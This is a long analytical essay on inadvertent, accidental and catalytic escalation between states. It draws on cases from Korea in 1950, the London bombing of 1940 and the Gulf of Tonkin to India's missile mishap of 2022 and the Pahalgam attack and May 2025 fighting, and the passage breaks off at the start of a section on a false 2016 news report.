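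Peng had some reason to expect this. MacArthur's orders then kept non-Korean troops south of a line in that area, and Britain had assured Zhou through India that only Koreans would be stationed near the border. Kim concludes that the measures meant to keep China out helped to bring it in. But by 19 October Peng knew that MacArthur had lifted the restriction, and the Chinese still went in, planning to defend a line further north. The hope of a bloodless occupation probably made the decision easier, but it seems unlikely that the decision depended entirely on it.

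Christensen's claim about the threshold and Kim's claim about the decision can both be right. Beijing clearly treated an American crossing of the parallel as a grave change in the war, but it had not settled how to respond. Its position shifted several times in two weeks as the prospects of Soviet help and of an American halt changed. Even with perfect intelligence from Beijing, the United States would have had trouble predicting the outcome.

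### A warning heard and dismissed

China's entry into the war was deliberate, since its leaders argued for days about whether to intervene and knew whom they would be fighting. The American escalation, sending troops across the 38th parallel, may have been inadvertent. RAND calls it inadvertent because Washington did not recognise how likely China was to intervene, and Beijing had tried "too subtly" to explain. But "too subtly" is a strange description of Zhou's message to Panikkar, in which he named the line and said what China would do if American troops crossed it.

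On a strict reading of the definitions, the crossing looks deliberate. The Americans had heard about the threshold from the Chinese premier, and they went ahead. Acheson spoke of the danger as one risk to weigh against another. On 9 October the Joint Chiefs told MacArthur that if he met Chinese troops, he should keep fighting as long as he had a reasonable chance of success, so they evidently thought he might meet them.

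But if the Americans believed that Zhou was bluffing, they believed that China did not care enough about the parallel to fight over it. They knew of the line and thought it unimportant, which fits the definition of inadvertent escalation. Truman's orders of September 1950 permitted the crossing only if Washington did not expect China to intervene, so the orders would have ruled it out if he and Acheson had taken the warning at face value. Germany's leaders in 1917, by contrast, believed that the United States would fight and sank its ships anyway.

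So the decision to cross was inadvertent, though only just. The label fits the following weeks less well, because the advance continued when China's threat already seemed to be coming true. The Joint Chiefs' instruction of 9 October weakened the condition in Truman's orders by letting MacArthur press on even against Chinese troops. On 24 October MacArthur removed the last limits on how far north his forces could go. Four days later an American assessment, quoted in Korean War Online's *Korean Service*, still described it as difficult to believe that China would have waited so long to intervene. By the end of the month signs that the Chinese had arrived worried the Joint Chiefs, yet MacArthur kept heading for the border.

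### NATO and the Soviet missile submarines

In the 1980s the American political scientist Barry Posen described a danger that the Soviet Union had not warned anyone about. In an article of 1982, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, and a book of 1991, *Inadvertent Escalation*, he asked whether a conventional war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could stay conventional. He feared that ordinary military operations could push Moscow into using nuclear weapons, in roughly these steps:

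1. NATO aircraft attack Soviet air-defence radars so that other aircraft can get through. The same radars would help to warn Moscow of bombers carrying nuclear weapons.
2. NATO navies hunt Soviet submarines in the Arctic Ocean. Some of these carry ballistic missiles, and under water they can be hard to tell from the submarines that attack ships.
3. The losses add up. Moscow can see less of what is coming, and it has fewer of the submarines it relies on to hit back after an American nuclear attack.
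4. Soviet leaders begin to fear that the United States will soon be able to disarm them with a nuclear first strike. They cannot be sure that this is not NATO's plan.
5. They use nuclear weapons while they still have them.

NATO could threaten the Soviet nuclear deterrent without intending to, through the combined effect of operations that different commanders would order for different reasons. It might attack the radars to protect its pilots and hunt the submarines to protect its supply ships.

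Posen named three underlying causes. The first is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The second is that military organisations prefer the offensive. An admiral would rather sink submarines near their bases than wait for them in the Atlantic, and civilian leaders may not know how far the war plans go. The third is the fog of war, the confusion in which commanders have to work. NATO might not know how many missile submarines it had sunk, and Moscow, with its radars failing, would have to guess whether the attacks on its nuclear forces were intentional or a side effect.

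Fear of a disarming American strike could more easily lead Soviet leaders to set off one nuclear weapon as a warning than to launch an all-out attack, since the United States would still have thousands of nuclear weapons with which to reply. A rough calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose that a disarming strike would do the Soviet Union 100 units of harm, and that Soviet leaders put its probability at *q*. The expected harm from waiting is then 100*q*. If an all-out Soviet attack would bring retaliation causing 95 units of harm, it makes sense only when *q* is above 95 per cent, and leaders are seldom that sure. If the expected harm from a single warning shot, meant to frighten NATO into calling off its attacks, was 20 units, including the chance that it failed, the shot would look better than waiting once *q* passed 20 per cent.

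The figures are invented, but they show that the danger does not depend on Soviet leaders choosing national suicide. RAND makes a similar point about smaller nuclear powers fighting the United States today. They would probably hold some weapons back as a threat after their first nuclear step, which might be a demonstration blast or an explosion in space.

The Soviet Union kept most of its warheads on land, so losing some submarines would not have left it helpless. This makes the scenario less likely but still possible. Missiles in fixed silos are an attacker's natural first target, and a government can save them by launching early only if it trusts its warning system. The submarines mattered because they were supposed to survive an attack that destroyed the silos.

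In 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the US Navy's most senior officer, published a strategy that openly included sinking Soviet missile submarines during a conventional war. He argued that this would shift the nuclear balance against Moscow and give it a reason to make peace. Posen's theory implies that the same pressure might make Moscow desperate, and that nobody could know in advance which effect would be stronger. No war tested either view. Escalation under Watkins's strategy would be deliberate, however, because a navy that sinks missile submarines to weaken the enemy's deterrent knows that it is crossing a threshold. Posen's label, inadvertent escalation, fits only if the leaders who approved the operation did not foresee what it would do.

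### Two ways to misjudge a step

RAND gives two sources of inadvertent escalation, which can operate together. Leaders may misunderstand how the opponent will see an act, or they may fail to foresee its second- or third-order consequences.

In Korea, Washington's main mistake was misreading how Beijing saw the advance. Officials had discussed for weeks whether China might intervene if American troops went north. They wrongly concluded that it would not, because they thought Beijing saw a limited operation against a defeated aggressor. The effect of their reassurances was harder to foresee. If Kim is right, telling Beijing that American troops would stay away from the border made intervention look less risky.

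Posen's scenario depends much more on knock-on effects. NATO intends an air raid to destroy a radar, but losing the radar leaves Moscow less able to see an attack coming, and fear of being caught blind may lead it to act first. A NATO planner could understand Soviet leaders perfectly well and still miss this danger by not considering what the air and naval campaigns would do together. Misreading can increase the danger, as when NATO assumes Moscow knows the attacks are purely conventional.

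To avoid misreading its opponent, a government needs good intelligence and people like Clubb, who can describe how things look from the other capital. It also has to study its own plans for knock-on effects, because intelligence about the opponent can't replace that work. The risk checklist by Mazarr and colleagues covers some of both. One question on it is whether an American action, alone or combined with others, could look to a rival like preparation for a disarming strike on its nuclear forces.

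### Information as the remedy

Threats cannot deter inadvertent escalation, as RAND points out, because the leaders do not know they are escalating. If a NATO commander thinks a radar is just another target, Soviet threats about attacks on the nuclear deterrent will not stop him from attacking it unless he first learns that the radar serves that deterrent.

Once an attacker knows that hitting a target would cross the other side's line, he may leave it alone. He may also decide that it is worth hitting anyway, but crossing the line is then a decision rather than a blunder, and the other side can try to influence it with a threat. During the 1991 Gulf War the United States warned Saddam Hussein, the ruler of Iraq, against using chemical weapons. This showed him where the line was and also implied that the United States would punish him for crossing it.

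The Korean case shows that giving the other side information is not enough if they do not believe it. Zhou's message came through an ambassador whom American officials distrusted, and from a government with an obvious interest in scaring them off. Visible preparations might have persuaded the Americans, but on 21 September, according to Kim, Mao ordered two senior colleagues to tell nobody that China intended to send troops. American intelligence picked up reports that the Chinese were clearing civilians from the border area to conceal the army's activity, and that some soldiers were crossing at night in civilian clothes. Secrecy made sense for an army that wanted to surprise a stronger enemy, but it also hid the best evidence that Zhou was serious.

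In Posen's scenario, Soviet leaders could have explained why NATO should spare certain radars and submarines only by admitting that without them they might be unable to answer a nuclear attack. RAND calls such an admission unthinkable. NATO would have learned what to hit if it ever wanted to disarm the Soviet Union. The admission would also have weakened the Soviet deterrent in peacetime, because a deterrent works only if the enemy believes it will survive. And NATO might have treated the plea as a trick to protect useful military targets.

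RAND adds several reasons for not announcing a threshold, even when doing so would reveal no secret weakness. Stating a threshold may imply that it was not convincing enough to be understood without words, and a clever opponent can find a move that leaves it unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. A government's thresholds may also change during a war. An attack that it would tolerate in an even fight could look like the start of its defeat when it is losing.

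The weaker a state's nuclear forces are, the more it needs its enemy to understand the danger, but the more it has to lose by explaining it. An outsider can sometimes explain it instead. Posen could publish in an academic journal what no Soviet official could say, and his readers had no reason to suspect a Soviet trick. After 1982 NATO's leaders had access to the argument, whether or not they accepted it. If they had fought such a war, they would have found it harder to say afterwards that nobody could have seen the risk.

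## Accidental escalation: the bombs that fell on London on 24 August 1940

Accidental escalation results from an event that the responsible leaders never intended. In Korea, by contrast, American leaders ordered the advance but misjudged how China would react. RAND counts the events of August 1940 among the most significant examples of accidental escalation. The Luftwaffe, Germany's air force, was then trying to defeat the Royal Air Force (RAF) over southern England so that Germany could invade.

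In the usual account, as in the RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Four*, German bombers hit London by mistake on the night of 24 August, the RAF bombed Berlin in retaliation the next night, and Hitler then took revenge by ordering an all-out attack on London and other British cities. The attack opened on 7 September with a raid on the London docks that killed 430 people, according to the London Museum's *Black Saturday*, and the raids went on for 57 nights in a row. This campaign, the Blitz, had killed 43,000 people by the time it ended the following May.

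### One accident and two decisions

Hitler had just repeated his ban on bombing London when the bombs fell on 24 August, the German historian Horst Boog writes in the RAF Museum's *The Battle Re-Thought*. The ban makes this first step accidental because, although the crews meant to drop their bombs, Hitler did not want them to fall on London. The ban also suggests that he saw an attack on the capital as crossing a threshold.

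The raid on Berlin was deliberate. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, told the head of the RAF that he wanted Berlin hit hard "now that they have begun to molest the capital." RAND observes that the victim of an accident typically believes the attacker meant it. Churchill may have believed that, but on Boog's account it hardly mattered, because the stray bombs gave him an opportunity he wanted. He expected Hitler to answer a raid on Berlin by bombing London, which would keep German aircraft from attacking British fighter bases.

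Germany's switch to bombing cities was deliberate too. On 31 August the Luftwaffe's staff told two air fleets to prepare a "reprisal" attack on London. On 4 September Hitler publicly threatened to erase British cities, and the next day he ordered the attack.

Some writers doubt that the first step was an accident. An article on HistoryNet points out that bombs fell on different parts of London at different times that night, some of them after 3 a.m., which suggests more than one lost formation. It also quotes the diary of Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, who wrote on 7 August of a coming "taste test" for London. The diary is good evidence that Nazi leaders expected to bomb London at some point, but it does not show that anyone ordered the attack of 24 August, and Hitler's ban of the same day counts against such an order. Several crews may have lost their way, or some may have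 ignored the ban, and in either case the bombing would still be accidental under RAND's definition.

There is more reason to doubt that the mistake mattered much. According to a historian's post on Oxford University Press's OUPblog, the RAF had been bombing targets in and near German towns since May, and bombs had been falling in and around London since mid-August. The Germans had already ordered raids on London as the last step before the planned invasion. People in western Germany, tired of nights in shelters, were demanding reprisals, so it was easy to call the first big raid "vengeance".

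Boog gives other reasons for the switch. One of the Luftwaffe's air corps had originally planned to draw British fighters into battle over London. By early September German intelligence believed that the RAF had only 150 to 300 fighters left, because it had trusted German pilots' inflated claims and underestimated British production. A final battle over London therefore looked winnable. Boog has no doubt that Hitler's anger about Berlin also contributed, but he warns that the surviving documents are too thin to reconstruct the decision.

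RAND says only that the Berlin raid "contributed" to the decision to begin the Blitz, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim. The stray bombs may have hastened the attack on London and certainly helped to justify it, but the attack could well have happened without them.

### Three routes to an accident

RAND's study describes three causes of accidental escalation. The August bombing resulted from the simplest, a technical or navigational failure, in which a crew flies to the wrong place or a part breaks. In the second, misidentification, the weapon goes where its operator sends it, but the target is not what the operator thinks it is.

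In the third route to accidental escalation, forces do something on purpose that their national leaders did not intend, as at Abu Ghraib. The escalation counts as accidental whether a soldier misread his orders or disobeyed them.

Accidental escalation can also occur when forces obey all their orders. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American units followed standard operating procedures that the country's leaders did not know about, and RAND says that this opened several potential paths to accidental escalation. The case closely resembles that of Bethmann-Hollweg in 1914, which RAND instead calls inadvertent. The difference seems to be that he ordered a plan without knowing its contents, whereas in 1962 the dangerous steps came from routines that nobody in Washington had specifically ordered. A machine that misinterprets its commanders' intent can similarly take steps they did not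 order.

Sometimes nobody can tell which route an event took. On 19 April 1775, British troops and colonial militia faced each other on the green at Lexington, Massachusetts. Somebody fired, both sides began shooting, and the American Revolutionary War had started. Historians still do not know who fired first. It may have been a nervous man whose finger slipped, or an angry one who wanted to start a fight. RAND can still call the shot accidental escalation, because neither commander ordered it. RAND adds that the shot began the war but did not cause it. The two sides were already close to fighting, and on a calmer day a stray shot might have led only to an apology.

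### The Gulf of Tonkin: an answer to an attack that never happened

On the night of 4 August 1964, two days after a real attack on the USS *Maddox*, *Maddox* and *Turner Joy* fired more than 370 shells at North Vietnamese boats that were not there. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008) explains how this happened. The weather was stormy, and each ship had a radar out of action. *Maddox*'s gunnery radar was probably detecting wave tops. Its sonar operators reported torpedo after torpedo, but they were probably hearing the ship's propellers echo off its rudder whenever it turned sharply to avoid the last reported torpedo.

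Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, soon began to suspect this. In a message that reached Washington at 1.27 in the afternoon, local time, he said that many of the reported contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful" and suggested a complete evaluation before anyone took further action. He later reported that he was certain the original ambush was genuine, but that the rest was confusing. Shortly after four o'clock, Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, told Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that there was a "slight possibility" that no attack had taken place, and advised him to delay any retaliation until they knew what had happened.

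An intercepted North Vietnamese message then seemed to settle the matter. Its sender claimed to have shot down two planes and lost two comrades. At 11.36 that night President Lyndon Johnson announced on television that American forces were striking back. The air raids destroyed an oil depot and hit 33 boats, and the United States lost two aircraft.

The message was actually about the battle of 2 August. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), reconstructed the episode from the agency's files. He concludes in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish* that the agency had combined two unrelated messages in one translation. The North Vietnamese navy had spent the night salvaging boats damaged two days earlier. The agency's summary reports left out nearly 90 per cent of the relevant intercepts, which would have shown that there had been no attack. Hanyok believes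 that agency staff wanted to support the Navy's account and passed on only what fitted it, but he does not think that anyone manufactured evidence. The Naval Institute's article, by contrast, accuses McNamara of deliberately distorting the evidence and misleading Congress.

The destroyers' gunfire hurt nobody, and the North Vietnamese were not sure where the ships were. But the air raids crossed a threshold, because they were the first overt American military action against North Vietnam.

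Johnson ordered the raids on false information, so how closely they resembled accidental escalation depends on what he and McNamara believed. If they thought North Vietnam had attacked again, the raids resembled an accident, because better equipment, more careful translation or a day's delay might have prevented them. If they knew how weak the evidence was and wanted a reason to strike, the escalation was deliberate. Both may be partly true, since the intercept was persuasive but Herrick and Sharp had both advised waiting.

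### The missile that landed in Pakistan

Pakistan did not retaliate when an Indian missile landed on its territory in March 2022, whereas the United States had retaliated in the Gulf of Tonkin for an attack that had not happened. The missile, a supersonic BrahMos cruise missile, took off on the evening of 9 March, turned towards Pakistan and came down near the town of Mian Channu. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that it flew 124 kilometres into the country and spent three minutes and 44 seconds over it. Pakistan's military said it had tracked the missile all the way, but its air defences did not shoot it down. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody.

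The political scientist Christopher Clary, in his War on the Rocks article *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch*, thought this might be the first time that one nuclear power had inadvertently launched a ballistic or cruise missile onto the territory of another. He also reports that India said nothing for two days. On 11 March it announced that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had fired the missile. On 15 March the defence minister told parliament that the missile had gone off during an inspection, called the release regrettable and said that India's safety procedures were of the highest order, according to Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022).

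That August an Indian inquiry blamed three officers instead of equipment. It found that they had departed from standard operating procedures, and the government dismissed them, as DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* reported. When one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in court, the air force said the crew had known that the missiles' "combat connectors" were still attached to a junction box but had failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing. Sharma, an engineering officer, replied that the procedures had "blatant gaps and ambiguities" about who should disconnect them, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). He also said his superiors had changed the exercise without telling him.

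Each side in the lawsuit had an interest in its own version. Even if the air force is right, the launch required several people to do the wrong thing or nothing, which is common in accidents with complicated systems. The launch was accidental on any of these accounts, because India's leaders did not want it.

Pakistan called the launch a "flagrant violation" of its airspace and accused India of "callousness and ineptitude". According to later press reports that Clary cites, it had considered retaliating, and perhaps prepared to do so, until it examined the crash site and found no serious damage. It then limited its response to protests.

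Pakistan had several reasons to let the matter drop. Its military was sure that the missile was unarmed, and its spokesman declined to attribute any intention to India. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) also points to the political calm. A ceasefire the two countries had renewed in 2021 was holding, and Pakistan was preoccupied with its Afghan border and India with its Chinese one. India eventually expressed "deep regret".

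If the missile had been launched three years earlier, it would have arrived during a crisis. In February 2019 India and Pakistan carried out air attacks against each other, Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, and India reportedly threatened to fire missiles if he came to harm. Clary thinks an accidental launch then could have been catastrophic. An Indian government lawyer later told a court that even the 2022 launch "could have led to a situation of war", but he was defending the dismissals and had good reason to stress how serious the mistake was.

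### Why leaders usually hold back

Pakistan's restraint fits a broader argument that the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2024) makes in *Wars are not accidents*. He argues that few wars in history have broken out without policymakers' authorisation, and that leaders often look for a way out when an incident could lead to one. During the Cuban missile crisis, American leaders held back after Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane. Full-scale war also did not follow when an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers in a drone attack in January 2024, or when Iran launched a large drone and missile attack on Israel that April.

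Iran meant to attack Israel, and the drone strike was not a malfunction, so these two cases are evidence of restraint under provocation more than of restraint after accidents. They still support the argument, because leaders who can hold back after a deliberate attack should find it easier to hold back after a mistake, provided they recognise it as one.

The argument is about how wars start and is weaker for wars already under way. In August 1940 Britain and Germany had been at war for almost a year, so neither had peace to preserve. Churchill was looking for ways to make Germany change its targets. Lin-Greenberg is right that leaders choose how to respond, but a leader who wants to escalate may find an accident useful.

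An accident becomes accidental escalation only if someone treats a threshold as crossed, which they can do without retaliating. The Americans plainly thought the loss of their spy plane was grave, even though they did not shoot back. In 2022 Pakistan objected to the missile but carried on as if it had not changed relations with India, so the launch is better called an accident that did not escalate. If the reports of Pakistan's preparations are true, its judgement depended partly on what the missile had hit. The same launch might have crossed a threshold if the missile had come down on a school.

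In wartime, an accident can look like a deliberate attack. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, formerly India's most senior military officer, described an accident during the fighting with Pakistan in May 2025 (The New Indian Express, *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak's Kirana Hills nuke facility*, 2026). India had sent a Harop, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives onto it, to destroy radars near the city of Sargodha. It found none, ran low on fuel and came down on the Kirana Hills, an area with reported links to Pakistan's nuclear programme. India had denied targeting the hills, but it was attacking Pakistan with other weapons at the time, so Pakistan had little reason to assume that this one had come down because it was low on fuel.

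### Preventing accidents and explaining them

Governments cannot deter accidents, but they can make them rarer, and the right method depends on the cause. Mechanical failures call for reliable design and safeguards that still work when people make mistakes. In 1985 an American Pershing 2 missile misfired during maintenance in Germany, but according to the US Army it stayed clamped to its launcher because it was not set up for firing. Crews who misidentify targets or skip steps need more training, and procedures that make each person's role clear. If Sharma's complaint is accurate, the BrahMos crew lacked such procedures.

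To avoid escalation by the third route, forces need to know what their leaders want and why. RAND suggests clear rules of engagement, which state when forces may shoot, along with firm discipline and good communications during an operation. If a government hides its intentions from its own officers for fear of leaks, one of them is more likely to guess wrong.

Forces that must be ready to act quickly are more prone to accidents, as American and Soviet nuclear forces were in the Cold War. Both countries later lowered their alert levels. In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to aim their long-range missiles at the open ocean by default, so that a missile launched by mistake would do no damage. Clary suggests that India and Pakistan could aim theirs at empty desert. But even very careful organisations have accidents. RAND cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who documented a series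 of them in the American nuclear forces despite the effort put into safety.

After an accident, only the side responsible knows that it was a mistake, but it can inform the other side by disclosing it promptly. A 1991 agreement requires India and Pakistan to promptly investigate any accidental violation of the other's airspace and report the results "without delay". They also have a military hotline for such incidents. When an Indian missile accidentally landed in Pakistan in 2022, India reportedly did not use the hotline, and Pakistani officials briefed the press before India admitted anything. The missile was over Pakistan too briefly for a call to help before it landed, but India could have called while Pakistan was deciding what to do.

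Governments have reasons to keep quiet about such an accident. Admitting it is embarrassing and helps a rival find the wreckage of an advanced weapon. India and Pakistan did not agree on any new safeguards in the two years after the accident. The Stimson Center thinks India saw a new agreement as a concession to Pakistani criticism. An agreement would also have undercut India's position that its cruise missiles have no nuclear role.

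Disclosure helps only if the other side wants to avoid escalation. If Germany had told Churchill on the morning of 25 August 1940 that its crews had made a mistake, he might have believed it and bombed Berlin anyway.

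## Catalytic escalation: the Pahalgam attack and the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025

Unlike a government that has caused an accident, one blamed for a third party's provocation has nothing to admit, and its denials sound just like a guilty government's.

The killing of 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025 may have been a provocation of this kind. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Two weeks later India fired missiles at Pakistan, and the two nuclear powers fought for four days. Whether this was catalytic escalation depends on who was behind the gunmen and what they wanted.

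### The Cold War idea

Cold War strategists feared that a small or new nuclear power might start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union and escape unharmed. The term "catalytic war" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction between other substances and is itself unchanged. Kahn included catalytic war on his list in 1960, and *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, was devoted to the idea.

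Many people thought a small nuclear state could not start a war between the superpowers by secretly firing one missile at an American port and hoping that Washington would blame Moscow. A real Soviet first strike would have aimed at the American bombers and missiles that could hit back, so a single explosion in a port would have looked odd. Once both superpowers had missiles that could survive an attack, an American president could wait to find out what had happened before responding. From 1963 Washington and Moscow had a direct line, and Soviet leaders would have had strong reason to use it. The small state would also have risked destruction if either superpower discovered what it had done.

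The catalyst also seemed to need a nuclear weapon. James Johnson, a nuclear strategy scholar who has tried to revive the idea of catalytic war, writes in a Modern War Institute essay that many considered it unlikely because terrorists would probably never get such a weapon.

These objections are much weaker if the catalyst uses ordinary weapons and chooses two countries that already expect the worst of each other.

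### Blaming the wrong country

In Lin's scheme, C carries out an attack on A that seems to come from B. A hits back at B, which sees this as an unprovoked attack. C doesn't need to do anything more, because A and B each believe the other started it. In a variation Johnson calls a double-sided catalytic attack, C strikes both countries and makes each blame the other.

Lin thinks the anonymity of computer networks may make such false-flag operations easier there than with physical weapons. The victim's existing beliefs also help them succeed. He imagines a country, Blue, that has suffered a cyberattack and has little hard evidence of who did it. Blue's government is likely to rely on what it already thinks of its rival, Red, and will easily find signs that seem to confirm Red's guilt, whether or not Red was involved. If Red's usual technical traces are missing, Blue can put that down to Red's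 skill.

In the earlier example, Green attacks Blue's radar station with a drone that carries Red's markings. If Blue initially thinks Red is nine times as likely as Green to be the attacker (the numbers here are invented), the markings should barely change those odds, because Green would have painted them on too. A radar recording of the drone taking off from Green's territory should change them much more. If Blue is 20 times as likely to have such a recording when Green is guilty as when Red is, the odds of Red to Green change from 9:1 to 9:20, and the probability that Red did it falls from 90 per cent to about 31 per cent.

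The 90 per cent came from Blue's history with Red, before anyone had looked at the wreckage. A catalyst may not need a disguise when the two sides are old enemies.

### From Pahalgam to the ceasefire

The gunmen at Pahalgam attacked a meadow popular with tourists. They asked people their religion and shot most of their victims at close range, many in front of their families. They killed 25 tourists, nearly all of them Hindus, and a local Muslim man who gave pony rides. The attack killed more civilians than any other terrorist attack in India since the one on Mumbai in 2008.

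A group calling itself The Resistance Front (TRF) claimed responsibility that day and again the next morning. On 26 April it withdrew the claim and said hackers had posted it. India regards the TRF as a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan.

On 23 April India suspended the treaty under which the two countries share the Indus river system. The next day Pakistan's National Security Committee expressed concern at the tourists' deaths and called attempts to link Pakistan to them "frivolous", according to Pakistan's Press Information Department (2025). Pakistan also stopped trade with India, closed its airspace to Indian airlines and said it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war. Two days later Pakistan's prime minister proposed an inquiry by neutral investigators, which India did not accept.

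Early on 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, called the strikes "measured, non-escalatory, proportionate, and responsible" in that morning's *Statement by Foreign Secretary* (2025). He said they were aimed at terrorist infrastructure and that Indian intelligence had warned of further attacks.

In a statement from Pakistan's Press Information Department (2025), the country's leaders called the strikes an "unprovoked, cowardly and unlawful act of war" and authorised their armed forces to respond. They said that India had hit civilian areas and mosques, and that Pakistan had shot down five Indian fighter aircraft. The foreign minister told ambassadors that 26 people had died (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Transcript of the Deputy Prime Minister/Foreign Minister's Briefing to the Islamabad-based Ambassadors*,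 2025).

India said that Pakistani fire killed 16 civilians over the next day or so. On 8 May India attacked air defences at Lahore, saying it was responding to Pakistani drones and missiles. Pakistan denied launching any. India later said that Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones against 36 places, while Pakistan claimed to have brought down 77 Indian drones. By 10 May each country was accusing the other of firing missiles at its air bases, and Pakistan had announced an operation against Indian air bases. Later that day senior officers of the two armies spoke by hotline and agreed on a ceasefire, after the American vice president and secretary of state had been in touch with both governments.

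Each government said that it was only responding. Misri called the Pahalgam attack "the original escalation" in his *Foreign Secretary's Statement* (2025) of 8 May. Pakistan said the escalation began with India's missiles. B would see it the same way in Lin's scheme, but Pakistan would probably have said this even if it had sent the gunmen.

India said it had avoided military sites, which is some evidence of restraint. But it fired missiles into Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province, and its leaders almost certainly knew that Pakistan might see this as crossing a threshold. The strikes were therefore deliberate escalation, whoever was behind the Pahalgam attack, as was Pakistan's reply.

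### The evidence about the gunmen

In May 2025 Misri based India's case on the TRF's two claims of responsibility, reposts of those claims by known Lashkar-e-Taiba accounts, eyewitness identifications, and communications between the attackers and Pakistan. He argued that the TRF withdrew its claim only because its handlers had realised how serious the consequences would be.

Pakistan replied that India had produced no verifiable evidence. Misri said that sharing evidence had failed before. India had given Pakistan extensive information after the Mumbai attacks, and after the 2016 Pathankot attack it had let a Pakistani team visit the site and had shared call records and DNA data. He said that neither case had progressed and that there was reason to believe Pakistan used such evidence to cover its tracks. This history explains India's refusal to share evidence, but it does not establish who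 planned the Pahalgam attack.

India's armed forces struck 15 days after the attack, but its National Investigation Agency did not file its first charges until 15 December 2025, nearly eight months after it. The charge sheet named seven accused, including Lashkar-e-Taiba and the TRF as an organisation, as India's public broadcaster reported in News On AIR's *NIA Files Chargesheet in Pahalgam Terror Attack Case* (2025). Three of the others were men whom Indian forces had killed in July 2025. A second charge sheet, in July 2026, named the head of Lashkar-e-Taiba, Hafiz Saeed, according to The Week's *NIA names LeT chief Hafiz Saeed as accused in Pahalgam terror attack* (2026).

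These are a prosecutor's accusations. Even if a court accepted all of them, they would connect the gunmen to Lashkar-e-Taiba but would not show that Pakistan's leaders had given the group its orders. The agency said in July 2026 that it was still investigating what it called a conspiracy by Pakistan.

The United Nations has not settled the question either. In July 2025 a UN sanctions monitoring team reported conflicting accounts from member states. One said the attack could not have happened without Lashkar-e-Taiba's support, while another rejected this and called the group "defunct", according to the newspaper Greater Kashmir. India's foreign minister told parliament that the monitors had accepted India's view of the TRF, but The Wire's *In Parliament, Jaishankar Celebrated UNSC's Acceptance of TRF as a Terrorist Entity* pointed out that they had not endorsed anyone's view.

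### Four possible answers

The mechanism behind the attack at Pahalgam depends on facts that remain in dispute.

| Who was behind the attack | What they wanted | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's leaders | Any aim | Deliberate escalation by proxy |
| Pakistani officers acting without their leaders' approval | Any aim | Accidental escalation, as an unauthorised act |
| Militants acting alone | A war between India and Pakistan | Catalytic escalation |
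| Militants acting alone | Something else | Doubtful |

If Pakistan's leaders sent the gunmen, there was no third party. The leaders would have been using a proxy to hide their part in the attack, and India would have identified its attacker correctly. If officers in Pakistan's intelligence service helped the gunmen against their leaders' wishes, there was still no third party, because those officers belonged to one of the two sides. The attack would then resemble the unauthorised strikes that RAND counts as accidental escalation.

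The attack was catalytic only if the militants acted on their own and wanted the two countries to fight. This is possible, and some analysts think they singled out Hindus and killed so many to force the Indian government to retaliate. But the TRF's retraction counts slightly against this, because a group that wanted a war had little reason to disown the attack just as war was becoming likely.

Misri said the attackers had two other aims: to ruin Kashmir's tourist trade, which had brought a record 23 million visitors the year before, and to turn India's religious communities against each other. The TRF's first statement objected to outsiders settling in Kashmir. Militants with these aims might not have cared whether a war followed, or might not have thought about it.

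Lin's definition does not settle that last case. It requires a third party that "succeeds in provoking" two others. People can provoke a fight without meaning to, but "succeeds" suggests that the third party was trying to. If the definition does require intent, India's strikes would resemble the American air raids after the Gulf of Tonkin, as deliberate escalation based on a false belief about who had attacked. The definition is equally unclear about AI agents that provoke a conflict nobody wanted.

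India's case rested only partly on Pakistan having ordered the attack. Misri also complained that Pakistan had done nothing about the militant groups on its territory in the two weeks after the attack. A government can hold another responsible for sheltering a group it does not command, so India might have struck the same places even if it had known that the gunmen were acting alone. Whether they were acting alone would still affect how the escalation is classified.

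### The hacking of Qatar's news agency

In May 2017 Qatar's state news agency published remarks in which the country's emir appeared to speak warmly of Iran and Hamas, the Palestinian armed group. Qatar said within hours that hackers had planted the quotations. Media in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates kept reporting them as genuine. On 5 June those two countries, along with Bahrain and Egypt, cut ties with Qatar and closed their borders, ports and airspace to it. The blockade lasted until January 2021.

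The hack is a clear case of Lin's scheme if an unknown hacker set Qatar's neighbours against it. But in July 2017 the *Washington Post* reported that, according to American intelligence officials, one of those neighbours, the UAE, had arranged the hack, either through its own people or through someone it had hired. The UAE denied it.

If the officials were right, the supposed third party was one of the blockading states and had invented a pretext for its own quarrel, so the hack was part of a deliberate escalation. The case would still be partly catalytic if the UAE had wanted to bring in Saudi Arabia, which might otherwise have stayed out. If the hackers were outsiders with their own reasons for wanting a rift in the Gulf, the case would be catalytic.

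Qatar's prompt denial did not help it. Its neighbours had older complaints, including its support for Islamist movements and the coverage of its television network, Al Jazeera. Leaders who already had reasons to escalate could use the incident whether or not they believed it was what it appeared to be, as with the bombs that fell on London in 1940.

### Johnson's case for taking the idea seriously again

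In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel should remember that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The report was false, as Israel's defence ministry then made clear.

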